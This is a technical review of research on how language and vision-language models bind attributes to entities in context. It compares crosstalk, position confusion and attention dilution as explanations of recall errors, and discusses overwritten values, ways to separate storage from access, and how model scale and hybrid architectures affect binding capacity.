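Dividing the scene helped in an analogy task, where the researchers showed the same pairs of objects either in one image or in three separate images. With separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy in listing all the features rose from 85% to 100%, and its accuracy on the analogy rose from 91% to 99%. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved on the analogy only from 56% to 60%, which is within the margin of error. The total number of objects in the context was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the gains, but the separate images may also have shown each object more clearly.

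Campbell and colleagues could not examine the activations of these commercial models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, later found that vision-language models use a spatial index that does not depend on an object's content, and traced binding errors to failures of this index. If this is right, the errors are more like confusing positions than blending colours and shapes.

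### Neighbours among objects of one kind

In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded which object a wrong answer came from. Their 524 images contain 1,773 objects in 529 groups. Each group has three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars in different colours. The 9,580 questions ask for the colour of an object at a given position, the position of an object with a given colour, the colour of an object's neighbour, or whether a statement such as "the middle car is red" is true. They count a wrong answer as misbinding if it is the colour or position of another object in the group.

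Five open models misbound on 19.84% of questions on average, and two commercial models on 7.55%.

| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Share of misbinding from an adjacent object | Answer matched nothing in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 82.7% | 7.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 84.7% | 7.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 78.7% | 7.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 77.0% | 6.9% |
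| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (commercial) | 80.1% | 5.8% | 78.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (commercial) | 81.5% | 9.3% | 84.6% | 7.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the open models average 16.3%. In every model except Gemini, more wrong answers named another entry in the group than matched nothing in it.

About 81% of the misbindings came from an adjacent object, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of competition between neighbours. But most of the groups are small, so random errors would often land on a neighbour too. In a row of three, the middle object is next to both others and each end object is next to one, so a model that picked a wrong object at random would pick a neighbour two times out of three. Across all the groups, random choice would give about 60%, and about 66% on questions that identify the target by its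 neighbour. There is still a preference for neighbours, but it is smaller than the 81% figure suggests.

Another test suggests that the measured rates overestimate misbinding. For 4,261 of the questions, the researchers cropped the image to the target and a narrow margin around it, then asked for the colour of the object shown. Misbinding fell from 34.3% to 15.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 21.8% to 11.2% in MiniCPM-V, which is good evidence that neighbours cause many of the errors in these two models. But the rate hardly changed in InternVL3 (13.6% to 13.4%) and rose in Gemini (7.2% to 9.0%).

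With most of the neighbours out of view, a model can rarely copy their colours, though some crops still contain fragments of an overlapping object. Other matches are probably coincidences, such as when a model calls a dark blue car black and another car in the group happens to be black. Cropping also changes the wording of the question and the scale of the image, so it does not give an exact count of these coincidences. Still, a large part of the commercial models' 7.55% may be errors in recognising a colour rather than in assigning it.

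Position confusion or crosstalk explains the remaining misbindings better than dilution does, but we can't use these errors to tell position confusion from crosstalk, because neighbouring objects in the image probably also have similar spatial marks.

### Similar names and similar facts in text

Similarity does more damage in long lists than in short ones, and a simple model shows why. Suppose an attention head scores every entry, and the right entry scores γ above the average rival. The rivals' scores vary randomly around that average with standard deviation σ. The probability that none of the n − 1 rivals overtakes the right entry is

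Φ(γ/σ)^(n − 1)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Entries that resemble the right one match the query better, so similarity lowers γ. With 20 entries, lowering γ from 3σ to 2σ reduces this probability from 97% to 65%. With 100 entries, the same change reduces it from 87% to 10%.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, prove an upper bound of this form on accuracy. The bound implies that γ must grow at least as fast as σ√(2 ln n) to keep accuracy constant, because a longer list is more likely to contain a rival with an unusually high score. The theorem covers a single retrieval step with independent, normally distributed scores. Scores in a real list are less regular, since one confusable name may score high every time.

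Ghaffari and colleagues also kept the context at 300 records and varied the distractors, the records other than the correct one. Distractors in the same format as the correct record lowered accuracy more than any other kind. The entries of a binding list already share one format, so such lists may be close to the worst case even when all the names are different. Near-identical names hardly affected the two most advanced of the three models, which suggests that strong models match names precisely enough to tell near-duplicates apart.

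Other models are less robust to similar names, apparently because of how they search. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' swaps to 22 models. Thirteen use rotary position embeddings the same way in every layer, and in all of these, place determined more answers than the name or the direct pointer did. The other nine are hybrids, which change or omit the position signal in some layers. In each hybrid, either the name or the direct pointer determined the most answers.

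Enouen and Galhotra tested whether the position signal was responsible by comparing small, 665-million-parameter models that differed only in this part of the design. Omitting rotary embeddings from the layers that attend to the whole text reduced the share of answers determined by place from 17.6% to 10.0% and raised the share determined by name from 56.6% to 68.6%. Limiting how far some layers could attend while keeping the embeddings did not produce this shift.

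The models with the weaker position signal were better at finding several relevant items in a long text, but worse at telling apart competing keys that shared words. This is what one would expect from a search by name, because a model needs another signal, such as position, to choose between two names that nearly match. This is the best evidence in text for crosstalk between similar entries, though it concerns overlap between names rather than between binding vectors. It is also indirect, because omitting the position signal may affect retrieval in other ways.

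Relations can also resemble each other, and Dai and colleagues found that similar relations give attributes similar marks. In one of their texts, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The crosstalk explanation predicts that a model asked what Bob serves as should wrongly answer "coach" more often than "guard". Dai and colleagues measured only the states, so this prediction remains untested.

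Experiments on tasks other than binding give mixed results. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), distractors that resembled the target more closely lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0% on an analogy task and from 87.8% to 79.7% on a maths task, but accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.8% on a third task. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models became less accurate and wrote longer chains of reasoning as distractors became more similar in meaning to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, so the models probably used the extra reasoning to check passages that looked relevant.

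### Overwritten values

Text often updates a fact it stated earlier. If a log gives a patient's blood pressure as 120 and later as 128, the current value is 128, but the state at "120" still links that number to blood pressure, because later text cannot change that state. *Learning to Forget* (2026) argues that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively suppressing outdated entries.

Psychologists call this problem, in which older material gets in the way of newer material, proactive interference. To measure it with their streams of updates, Wang and Sun varied the number of values per key from 3 to 400 and asked for the last value of each of the 46 keys. The number of current pairs stayed at 46, while the text grew from 138 key-value pairs to 18,400.

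Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Wang and Sun saw this pattern in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. The largest models were still fairly accurate at 400 updates, but by then accuracy had dropped to zero for all but one model in the next size group. The experiment does not separate the effect of the number of old values from the effect of text length, and neither does their fixed-length control, which kept the number of updates per key constant.

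In this task, every value of "visual art" follows the same words, so a search by name can't distinguish the current value from the others. Only their order shows which is current. A model that found all the values of a key but had no information about their order would have to guess, and would be right a third of the time with 3 values and 0.3% of the time with 300.

The errors changed as updates accumulated. With few updates, wrong answers were usually the key's values from just before its latest one, as position confusion predicts. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream. With the most updates, the models increasingly gave values that were never in the key's history or gave no value at all. Many of the remaining errors were values from the first few updates. This last pattern could reflect a signal too weak to single out any entry, as in dilution.

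Misunderstanding the task does not explain the errors. When Wang and Sun asked models where the answer would be, the models correctly placed it at the very end, but their accuracy did not improve. Telling a model to forget a key's earlier values hardly helped either. The errors then clustered just before that instruction, as though it marked a new end of the list.

Inserting an invented exchange among the updates did improve accuracy. In it, the user asked for the current values and the assistant gave made-up answers. A new request and the remaining updates followed. With this boundary, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates as it normally was at 30 to 45. The boundary slightly lengthens the text and removes none of the old values, so it would not have helped if the number of tokens alone were the problem. It must have made the old values interfere less with the current ones.

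### When the first value beats the last

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), Chattaraj and Raj used the same kind of stream but asked for either the first or the last value of each key. They compared 39 models with complete results, from 1 billion to an estimated 2.5 trillion parameters. Both questions used identical streams, so stream length could not explain any difference between the results.

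Every model did better overall on the first value than on the last. Average accuracy on first values was 96.0% with 50 values per key, 72.9% with 100, 45.5% with 200 and 24.6% with 300. Accuracy on last values fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. People in comparable experiments usually forget older associations more readily than newer ones.

Chattaraj and Raj sorted the wrong answers by origin, adding 15 models with partial results.

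| Type of error | When asked for the first value | When asked for the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Gave another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Gave a value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Gave a value that was not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Gave a nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Almost none of the errors assigned one key's value to another key, even with 46 keys and thousands of updates. The models kept values attached to the right keys but lost track of which value was current. Crosstalk between the marks of different keys would have made the models confuse one key's value with another's. Errors where the model gave no value are harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to find the value or may have left the key out of its reply.

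Chattaraj and Raj found a very low rate of invented values, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that they become common at high loads. The two studies used different models. Chattaraj and Raj also excluded any session in which a model answered for fewer than half of the keys, which may have removed some of the worst failures.

With three values per key, the positions of the same-key errors show a bias only when the question is about the last value. On a scale from 0 for the start of a key's history to 1 for the end, the wrong answers to that question had an average position of 0.12. Random choice between the first and second values would give 0.25, so the errors were biased towards the first value. When the question was about the first value, the average was 0.72, close to the 0.75 that random choice between the second and third values would give. Chattaraj and Raj instead read the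 two averages as evidence of two opposite biases. With many values per key, the average position approached the middle for both questions, as it would if the models had almost no information about order.

The researchers suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them, but they acknowledge that they did not examine any activations. The experiment's design may explain part of the gap more simply. Each stream opens with one value for each of the 46 keys, so the first values form a block at the start, while the last values are scattered among the shuffled updates. The block is probably easier to find, which is consistent with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models mark the beginning of a list most clearly.

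Some individual scores look unreliable. OpenAI's o1 recalled first values perfectly even with 300 per key, but its summary score for last values was 22.0 out of 188. A model gets exactly that score if it is always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, got the same score. Such an abrupt drop could come from replies that hit a length limit, a problem Wang and Sun had when they tested reasoning models. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% on first values with three per key and 76% with 300, which also makes little sense as a measure of memory.

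### Reordered and scattered facts

Changing the order of whole facts need not make a list harder. If a model marks facts as first and second, then changing "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam" to "Joe loves jam, Ann loves pie" gives Ann the second mark instead of the first. Zhou tested this by measuring how the model's state changed between a question about one fact and a question about another. If the state encodes order, this change should reverse direction when the two facts trade places, so the cosine between the changes before and after the swap should be near −1. If it encodes the names, the change should stay the same. The cosine was negative in all three main models and in 11 others, but was only −0.44 in the weakest case.

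On this account, reordering should mostly affect which entries a model gets wrong. When a pair moves from the start of a long list to the middle, its position becomes harder to distinguish from its neighbors, and another pair takes the easier position at the start. Average accuracy could stay the same while the answer to a particular question changes.

Removing or reordering some entities' attributes is a harder test, because the facts no longer appear in the same sequence for every person. In some of their stories about three entities, Dai and colleagues removed attributes of the second and third entities, such as two of the cities where a person had lived. In others, they shuffled the order of those attributes. They left the first entity's facts unchanged, so the story still introduced the relations in the same order.

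The grid of marks remained after both changes, though individual attributes moved within it. A projection fitted to the altered stories predicted the entity and relation numbers in the original ones with an R² of about 0.8, and one fitted to the original stories worked equally well on the altered ones. Shifting the mark by one relation redirected the answer as before. The model therefore seems to number a relation when the story introduces it and to reuse that number whenever the relation comes up again. A count of attributes within each person's passage would have given the wrong number after shuffling.

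These tests measure whether the marks remain readable. They do not measure how often the model answered wrongly or whether its wrong answers named another person's attribute. The stories were also too short for crowded marks to cause much trouble.

In Wang and Sun's tests, accuracy collapses suddenly on sequential streams but declines gradually on mixed ones. Both versions contain the same pairs and the same number of tokens, so the difference shows that order affects accuracy. In a sequential stream, each key's updates form an unbroken run, so the model can find the current value on the last line before the key changes. In a mixed stream, the model has to work out which of a key's scattered mentions came last.

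## Which explanation predicts the errors

Crosstalk, position confusion and attention dilution all predict more mistakes on longer lists, so a falling recall curve doesn't favour any of them. Their predictions differ on where in the list errors fall, which wrong answer the model gives, and how errors change when the text gets longer but the number of pairs stays the same. The table compares these predictions with results from earlier sections. The crosstalk column assumes that each pair stays at its own tokens and that the marks overlap.

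| | Crosstalk | Position confusion | Attention dilution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors fall | Where marks lie closest together (the middle and later places, going by Zhou's measurements) | In the middle of the list | Evenly, unless the right token's margin depends on its place | Ravulapalli and Chadha found the best recall for early pairs; Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the clearest place signal at both ends |
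| Which wrong answer | The attribute of the pair with the most similar mark | A nearby pair's attribute | No particular pair's, and possibly a word absent from the text | After swaps, answers clustered near the indicated place; in update streams, wrong values almost always belonged to the right key |
| Longer text, same load | No change | Little change | More errors, if the added text attracts attention | Padding short lists barely changed the mixture of mechanisms; 256 tokens of filler cut median recall of eight pairs from 0.54 to 0.20 |

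Each explanation has some support, but none fits every row. Filler adds no marks or places, so the drop from 0.54 to 0.20 seems to favour dilution. But very long filler also blurred the place signal in Gemma-2-2B, so length can act through position too. Gong tested dilution more directly in the N-back task, and found that sharpening attention helped very little, while weakening the content of the other letters helped a lot.

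Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, separated the effect of text length from the effect of competing values. Their texts overwrote a variable's value several times, and unrelated lines kept the texts equally long. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when no line overwrote the variable in question, and its accuracy fell as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. The most recent old value came up more often than it would by chance, as position confusion predicts.

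### Position against vector overlap

Ravulapalli and Chadha made the most direct comparison by trying to predict which individual trials a model would get wrong. Their two predictors were the queried pair's position in the list and the overlap between the vectors at the entity tokens. They measured how much the overlap improved a prediction that already included position.

The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trial the model got wrong has a higher predicted risk of error than a randomly chosen trial it got right, with ties counting as half. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if a model gets 20% of questions about the first half of a list wrong and 60% of questions about the second half wrong, with equally many questions about each, a predictor based only on which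 half the question is about has an AUROC of 0.71.

Position alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.593 to 0.843. Adding overlap changed the AUROC by between −0.0005 and +0.0048 in the seven models tested. The largest gain amounts to ranking only about one more pair of trials in 200 correctly.

This is good evidence against one version of crosstalk, in which a model fails because the name in the question resembles other names in the list. It is much weaker evidence against crosstalk between binding vectors, because in most of these models the raw entity vectors mainly reflect place in the list. If the binding vectors for the fifth and sixth pairs overlap by the same amount on every trial, a prediction based on position already accounts for any errors the overlap causes, so adding the overlap can't improve it.

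Position predicts the errors, but that doesn't establish that the model confuses one position with another. An entity-attribute pair's position also determines its distance from the question, so a model whose attention weakens with distance would show a position effect without confusing positions.

Neither vector similarity nor adjacency predicted which wrong answer the model would give. The wrong obligation belonged to the entity with the most similar vector in 12% to 19% of failures, compared with 20% expected by chance. It belonged to a neighbouring entity no more often than expected by chance. The similarity rates could fall below chance if some wrong answers came from outside the list. If a quarter did and the rest were spread randomly over the other listed entities, each of those entities would account for only 15% of failures. Counting answers from outside the list would test dilution,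 the only one of the three explanations that predicts them.

The lack of a preference for neighbours doesn't rule out position confusion, because a very blurred place signal hardly favours neighbours. In the earlier example with 20 groups, a σ of 4 and the right answer in tenth place, about 16% of wrong answers would come from the two adjacent groups if the model used place alone, compared with 11% if errors were random.

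### What the mixture model predicts

The mixture of place, name and direct pointer predicts which answer a model gives, and its predictions have an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested only the place term against vector overlap, so their negative result doesn't apply to the full mixture.

The two studies also predict different things. In a swap experiment, the researchers decide which group each signal indicates, and the formula predicts how the model will divide its answers among the groups. On an ordinary trial, all three signals indicate the right group, so the formula always gives that group the highest score. It can still estimate how often errors should occur at each position and which wrong groups the model should choose most often. But it can't identify which trials will fail unless researchers measure where the signals pointed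 on each one.

A fairer comparison would fit all three terms to ordinary trials from models that often fail. The formula comes from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the small models in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests may be less able to fall back on names and pointers.

### An early advantage or a U-shape

The errors that Ravulapalli and Chadha report follow a primacy curve, with the best recall for early pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a U-shaped curve with peaks at both ends of the list, but it plots how often the indicated place decides the answer after a swap, not errors. When they made the place agree with the name or the direct pointer, as happens on an ordinary list, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer that both indicated. Place can therefore have a U-shaped influence without producing U-shaped recall.

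The 256 tokens of filler before the question could explain why the last pairs had no advantage in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests. With about four tokens per line and no filler, the first of eight pairs is about eight times as far from the question as the last. With the filler, the first pair is only about 11% farther away, so being last brings little benefit.

Filler would remove an advantage for late pairs, but it doesn't explain why early pairs do better. Early pairs may be easier to tell apart because later marks lie closer together, as Zhou measured. If so, part of the position effect that outperformed vector overlap is itself crosstalk between marks. Plotting recall by position for the same model with and without filler would show how much of the difference between the two curves comes from the filler.

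### Why recall curves cannot separate storage from access

A model that answers wrongly may have lost the pair, or it may have stored the pair and failed to find it. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-stage sketch, s is the probability of storing the pair, a is the probability of finding a stored pair, and b is the chance level. Recall is then

p = b + (1 − b)·s·a

Recall depends on s and a only through their product, which equals (p − b) / (1 − b). Swapping their values, or choosing others with the same product, therefore leaves recall unchanged. Because s and a can take different values at each load, this holds for any recall curve between chance and perfect recall.

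With the median recall figures for eight pairs, s·a falls from 0.52 without filler to 0.17 with it. The filler could have destroyed about two thirds of the stored pairs or made them impossible to find, and these figures fit either explanation. Wang and Sun also inferred that models have a "finite, resource-like representational capacity" from similar declines under several kinds of load, but a limit on how well models search would produce the same curves.

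Later tokens cannot change the states at earlier ones, so filler after a list leaves the list's states unchanged. If storage means the states at a pair's own tokens, the filler cannot have reduced s, and the whole drop must come from access.

The model's states for the first pair do not depend on how many pairs follow. If recall of the first pair falls as the researcher adds more pairs after it, the cause must be access. This doesn't hold for later pairs, because the pairs before them may affect how well the model marks them. Access also covers more than the search itself, since an intact mark can be hard to distinguish from the marks that come after it.

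### An experiment that would separate them

Ravulapalli and Chadha propose changing the address at one entity, or the representation of its value at a later token, and predicting which answer will change while the other bindings stay the same. To separate storage from access, researchers could apply two repairs to trials that a model gets wrong:

1. To repair storage, copy in the states at the queried pair's own tokens from another list in which the model finds that pair. Leave the states at the question alone.
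2. To repair access, leave the list alone and replace the query vectors at the last token, which determine what the model searches for, with those from a successful run.

If only the first repair works, the model stored the pair badly, and if only the second works, it stored the pair but searched for it badly. Repeating both repairs with different numbers of pairs, in texts of the same length, would show which failure grows with the number of pairs. Copying states from unrelated lists and making random changes of the same size would show whether the repair depends on the content of the copied states.

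The second repair should change the query vectors, not the attention weights. If researchers forced the model to attend to "pie", it would answer "pie" even if nothing at that token linked the pie to Ann, because the researchers would have supplied the link.

### Studies that have run part of this experiment

No published study seems to have applied both repairs to ordinary binding lists while varying the number of pairs. The closest on the same task is the companion paper by Ravulapalli and colleagues, who gave 16 models eight pairs, 64 random filler tokens and a question. They trained a probe to identify the right obligation from the state at the last token of the question. Two models made too few errors to measure. In the other 14, the probe was right on a median of 29% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random among the listed obligations. The highest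 figure was 65%, in OPT-1.3B.

When the list of obligations stayed fixed and the entity in the question changed, the probe's output tended to change to match the new entity, so it was not simply detecting which obligations were in the list.

They then used the probe to correct the models. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they shifted the state at the last token towards the probe's answer. On lists of six pairs with 256 tokens of filler, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%. The shifts repaired 10% to 67% of errors, compared with 2% to 18% for random shifts of the same size.

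The last token can hold the right obligation only after the model has retrieved it. So in the errors where the probe succeeded, storage and access had both worked at least partly, but the model failed to use what it retrieved. The formula for recall would need a third factor to include this step. In most errors the probe also failed, and those could come from either a lost pair or an unsuccessful search.

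A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the model has lost a pair. In a test with two entities, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that a probe read an entity's own colours only slightly better than the other entity's, and that the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that a model rereads the pair from its source when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a lasting slot.

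*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) used only two keys, each with its own value, and put filler after each. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, a probe at the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B identified the right value on 74% of the trials in which the model chose another candidate. With 512 tokens, it did so on 39%. Random choice among about 50 candidates would be right 2% of the time, but a probe that registered only the two stored values, and not which key each belonged to, could do much better.

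Karim and colleagues also copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. Late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, and late feed-forward layers tended to corrupt it. Restating the correct pair every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400 at 1,024 tokens. This improvement doesn't show whether the model fails to store the pair or fails to access it, because a fresh copy near the question would help in either case.

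Guo and colleagues came closest to testing storage and access separately, though their load was the number of old values, not the number of entities. They took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and wrote a version of each with the same values in the same places, but with the earlier lines referring to other variables so that nothing competed with the current value. They then copied parts of the successful run into the failed run and measured how much of the difference in answer scores this recovered.

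Copying the key vectors of the old values recovered 49% of the difference, while copying those of the current value moved the scores 21% in the wrong direction. This suggests that the model had stored the current value well enough but attended too much to the old ones. However, the copied keys mark the old lines as being about other variables, so copying them necessarily removes the competition.

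In the much smaller Pythia-160M, copying the current value's key did help, correcting 92.8% of errors when the question came immediately after the update. It corrected only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came before the question. A good key for the current value was therefore usually not enough when other text separated the update from the question.

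*ATTUNER* (2026) is a useful guide to the access repair, although it studies a different kind of system, one that saves time by reusing activations computed separately for different pieces of text. On MuSiQue, a question-answering test, this reuse lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 34.8%. Restoring the attention weights from a full run, while keeping the reused contents, brought accuracy back to 47.9%. The reused contents were therefore good enough, though the restored weights also supplied the information about where to look.

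*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) shows how the repair can go wrong. In networks with an explicit memory, a decoder could read about 52% of the stored associations even when the network answered at chance. But replacing the network's query with the stored key cut accuracy from 93–97% to 19–40% in networks that had solved the task. Anyone repairing access in a language model should first check that the change doesn't break answers the model already gets right.

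The explanation may also differ between kinds of information. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Why Can't They Remember?*, 2026) studied models that listen to a conversation and must later name a background sound from its first turn. When the models failed in the longest conversations, a probe still identified the sound 48% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models' attention was about as concentrated on failed trials as on successful ones, and they did not attend less to the first turn as conversations grew. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models kept the sound in a form that the later layers could not use well, and that misdirected attention played only a limited role.

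## What larger models and more training change

Among small models, the larger ones can hold more pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a power law to the 11 models for which they could measure K50, the load at which recall has fallen halfway to chance:

K50 = c × N^0.82

Here N is the number of parameters, up to 3 billion, and c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies K50 by 2^0.82, or about 1.8, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 6.6. The fitted K50 is roughly 2 pairs at 125 million parameters, 11 at 1 billion and 27 at 3 billion.

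The fit has an R² of 0.73. The 95% interval for its exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, which includes 1, the value at which K50 would grow in proportion to size. The 11 models come from only four families. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the law after looking at the data, so it still needs a test on models chosen in advance.

The researchers checked whether the trend depends on using the midpoint by also measuring the area under the recall curve. The area needs no threshold, so they could include OLMo-2-1B, whose recall never fell to one half. The area also grew with model size, with an exponent of 0.33 and an interval of 0.29 to 0.48. This exponent isn't comparable to the midpoint's, because the area covers only the lists that the researchers tested.

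The law may not describe binding in the smallest models. A model that guesses among the attributes in the list would have a K50 of about 1.9, close to the law's value for 125 million parameters. Some of the growth in K50 with model size could therefore come from the smallest models having barely learned to bind.

Size may also help less when a task demands high recall. Let q be the normalised recall that a task requires. If every model's curve follows the logistic function, the exponent for the load at which recall falls to q is

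exponent(q) = 0.82 + ln((1 − q)/q) × Cov(ln N, 1/slope) / Var(ln N)

At q = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and the exponent is 0.82. At q = 0.9 the logarithm is −2.2, so the exponent is lower if larger models have shallower curves. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not calculate this covariance, but their models with a higher K50 tended to have shallower curves. Suppose one model has a K50 of 8 and a slope of 1.8, and a model ten times larger has a K50 of 53 and a slope of 0.8. The larger model's K50 is 6.6 times higher, but accuracy falls to 90% at 2.4 pairs for the smaller model and 3.4 pairs for the larger one, a ratio of only 1.4.

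### Thresholds in models of up to 12 billion parameters

The relation with size is much less regular in the wider sweep, which recorded only the threshold k*. The table gives some results, with "at least 24" for models that reached the sweep's limit.

| Models | Recipe | Parameters | k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Older | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| OPT | Older | 1.3B, 6.7B | 10, at least 24 |
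| Qwen2.5 | Modern | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, at least 24, 16 |
| OLMo-1 | Modern | 7B | at least 24 |
| OLMo-2, before and after instruction tuning | Modern | 7B | 16 at every stage |

The largest Pythia model in the table has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. The size law predicts a 16-fold increase in capacity, but the threshold stays between 3 and 6. Qwen2.5 improves faster than the law predicts up to 3 billion parameters, then gets worse.

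These findings need not conflict. The law covers models of up to 3 billion parameters, and within that range both families' thresholds rise with size. The reversals occur in larger models, to which nobody has fitted the law. A trend across families can also hold even if one family hardly follows it. In addition, k* and K50 can differ widely for the same model, as they do for OPT-1.3B. Full recall curves for models above 3 billion parameters would show whether growth stops there.

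Ravulapalli and Chadha associate the differences in the sweep with the training recipe, which covers a model's data, architecture, optimiser and era. The median threshold is 3 for the 17 older models and 16 for the 12 modern ones. But the modern models are also larger, with a median of about 7 billion parameters compared with about 1.3 billion for the older ones. If the size law held that far, the difference in size alone would raise capacity about fourfold, which is most of the gap between the median thresholds.

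Size can't be the whole explanation, because models of about 7 billion parameters have thresholds from 4 (Pythia) to at least 24 (OPT and OLMo-1). Whether a model is older or modern doesn't explain this spread either, since Pythia and OPT are both older and OLMoE, a modern model, reaches only 6. When the researchers accounted for size in the 11 models with a measured K50, whether the recipe was older or modern had no detectable effect. Only three of those models were modern, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

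### Instruction tuning and training on code

The OLMo-2 threshold, k*, stayed at 16 after each stage of instruction tuning, from supervised fine-tuning to the final instruction-following model. Because k* can only equal one of the loads tested, recall could have changed at every load without changing k*.

Training on code seems to help more, at least when facts change. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared models with versions trained further on code. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, then up to 12 operations that added, removed or moved objects. The model then had to state what each box contained.

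If no operation affects a box, the model only has to look up the box's contents, as in a binding list. The original Llama 7B gave the correct contents for 98% of these boxes but only 4% of the boxes that had changed. Code training improved results on changed boxes in Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B. It also improved simple lookup in the 13B model, which the 70B model already did almost perfectly. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B gained little.

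The code-trained models had also received more training overall, which could explain part of the gain. Further training on mathematics had no consistent benefit, but most of the mathematics datasets were much smaller. Instruction tuning helped the models without extra code training, especially the smaller ones, and had mixed effects on the code-trained ones. Every prompt had seven boxes, so Kim and colleagues' results don't show whether code training raises the number of pairs a model can hold.

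### Hybrid models

Some newer models replace part of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size state and update it at every token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used Gated DeltaNet layers, whose state is a matrix S. At each token, a head computes a key k and a value v and changes the matrix to

α × S × (I − 2β × k × kᵀ) + v × kᵀ

The last term adds the new key-value pair. The term in brackets changes what the matrix already holds under that key, and α makes older content fade. To read the memory, the head multiplies S by a query. If the stored keys are perpendicular, a query equal to one key returns only that key's value. Otherwise, it also returns parts of the other values.

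This is a form of summed storage, so it should suffer from crosstalk. The keys in their large model have 96 dimensions, so a head can keep at most 96 keys fully separate. An attention layer avoids this limit by storing each token's key and value individually, which takes much more memory.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models to recall one entry from a list of bits. A purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. A transformer and a hybrid with both attention and recurrent layers were nearly perfect at every length. A hybrid can therefore use its attention layers to look up facts that the recurrent state can't hold reliably.

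They also trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, Olmo Hybrid, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size and training recipe. RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks in long texts, gave these scores:

| Model and method for extending its context | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
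| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

With the same extension method, the hybrid scores 6 points higher than Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens and 3 points lower at 4,000. The rest of the hybrid's lead comes from DroPE, which removes the rotary position embeddings late in training. The comparison also slightly favours the hybrid, because three quarters of Olmo 3's layers can attend only to a window of nearby tokens. A transformer with full attention in every layer might do better on long texts.

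Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, tested the same two models on binding. Each prompt linked two entities to different attributes, then asked which entity had a given attribute, with filler placing 32 to 1,024 tokens between the facts and the question. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. A model that had only lost the pairing would be right half the time, so a score below chance suggests a bias towards the wrong entity.

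The question gives the attribute and asks for the entity, so a search by name doesn't work. The hybrid's advantage might be smaller if the question named the entity, but Li and Merrill did not test this. They also always used two entities, so the effect of hybrid layers on K50 remains unmeasured.

### Training a small model on the task itself

Pretrained models learn to bind as a by-product of predicting text. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers from scratch on the binding task alone. A model with about 5 million parameters learned about 3.7 pairs, 26 times the 0.14 that the size law predicts for its size.

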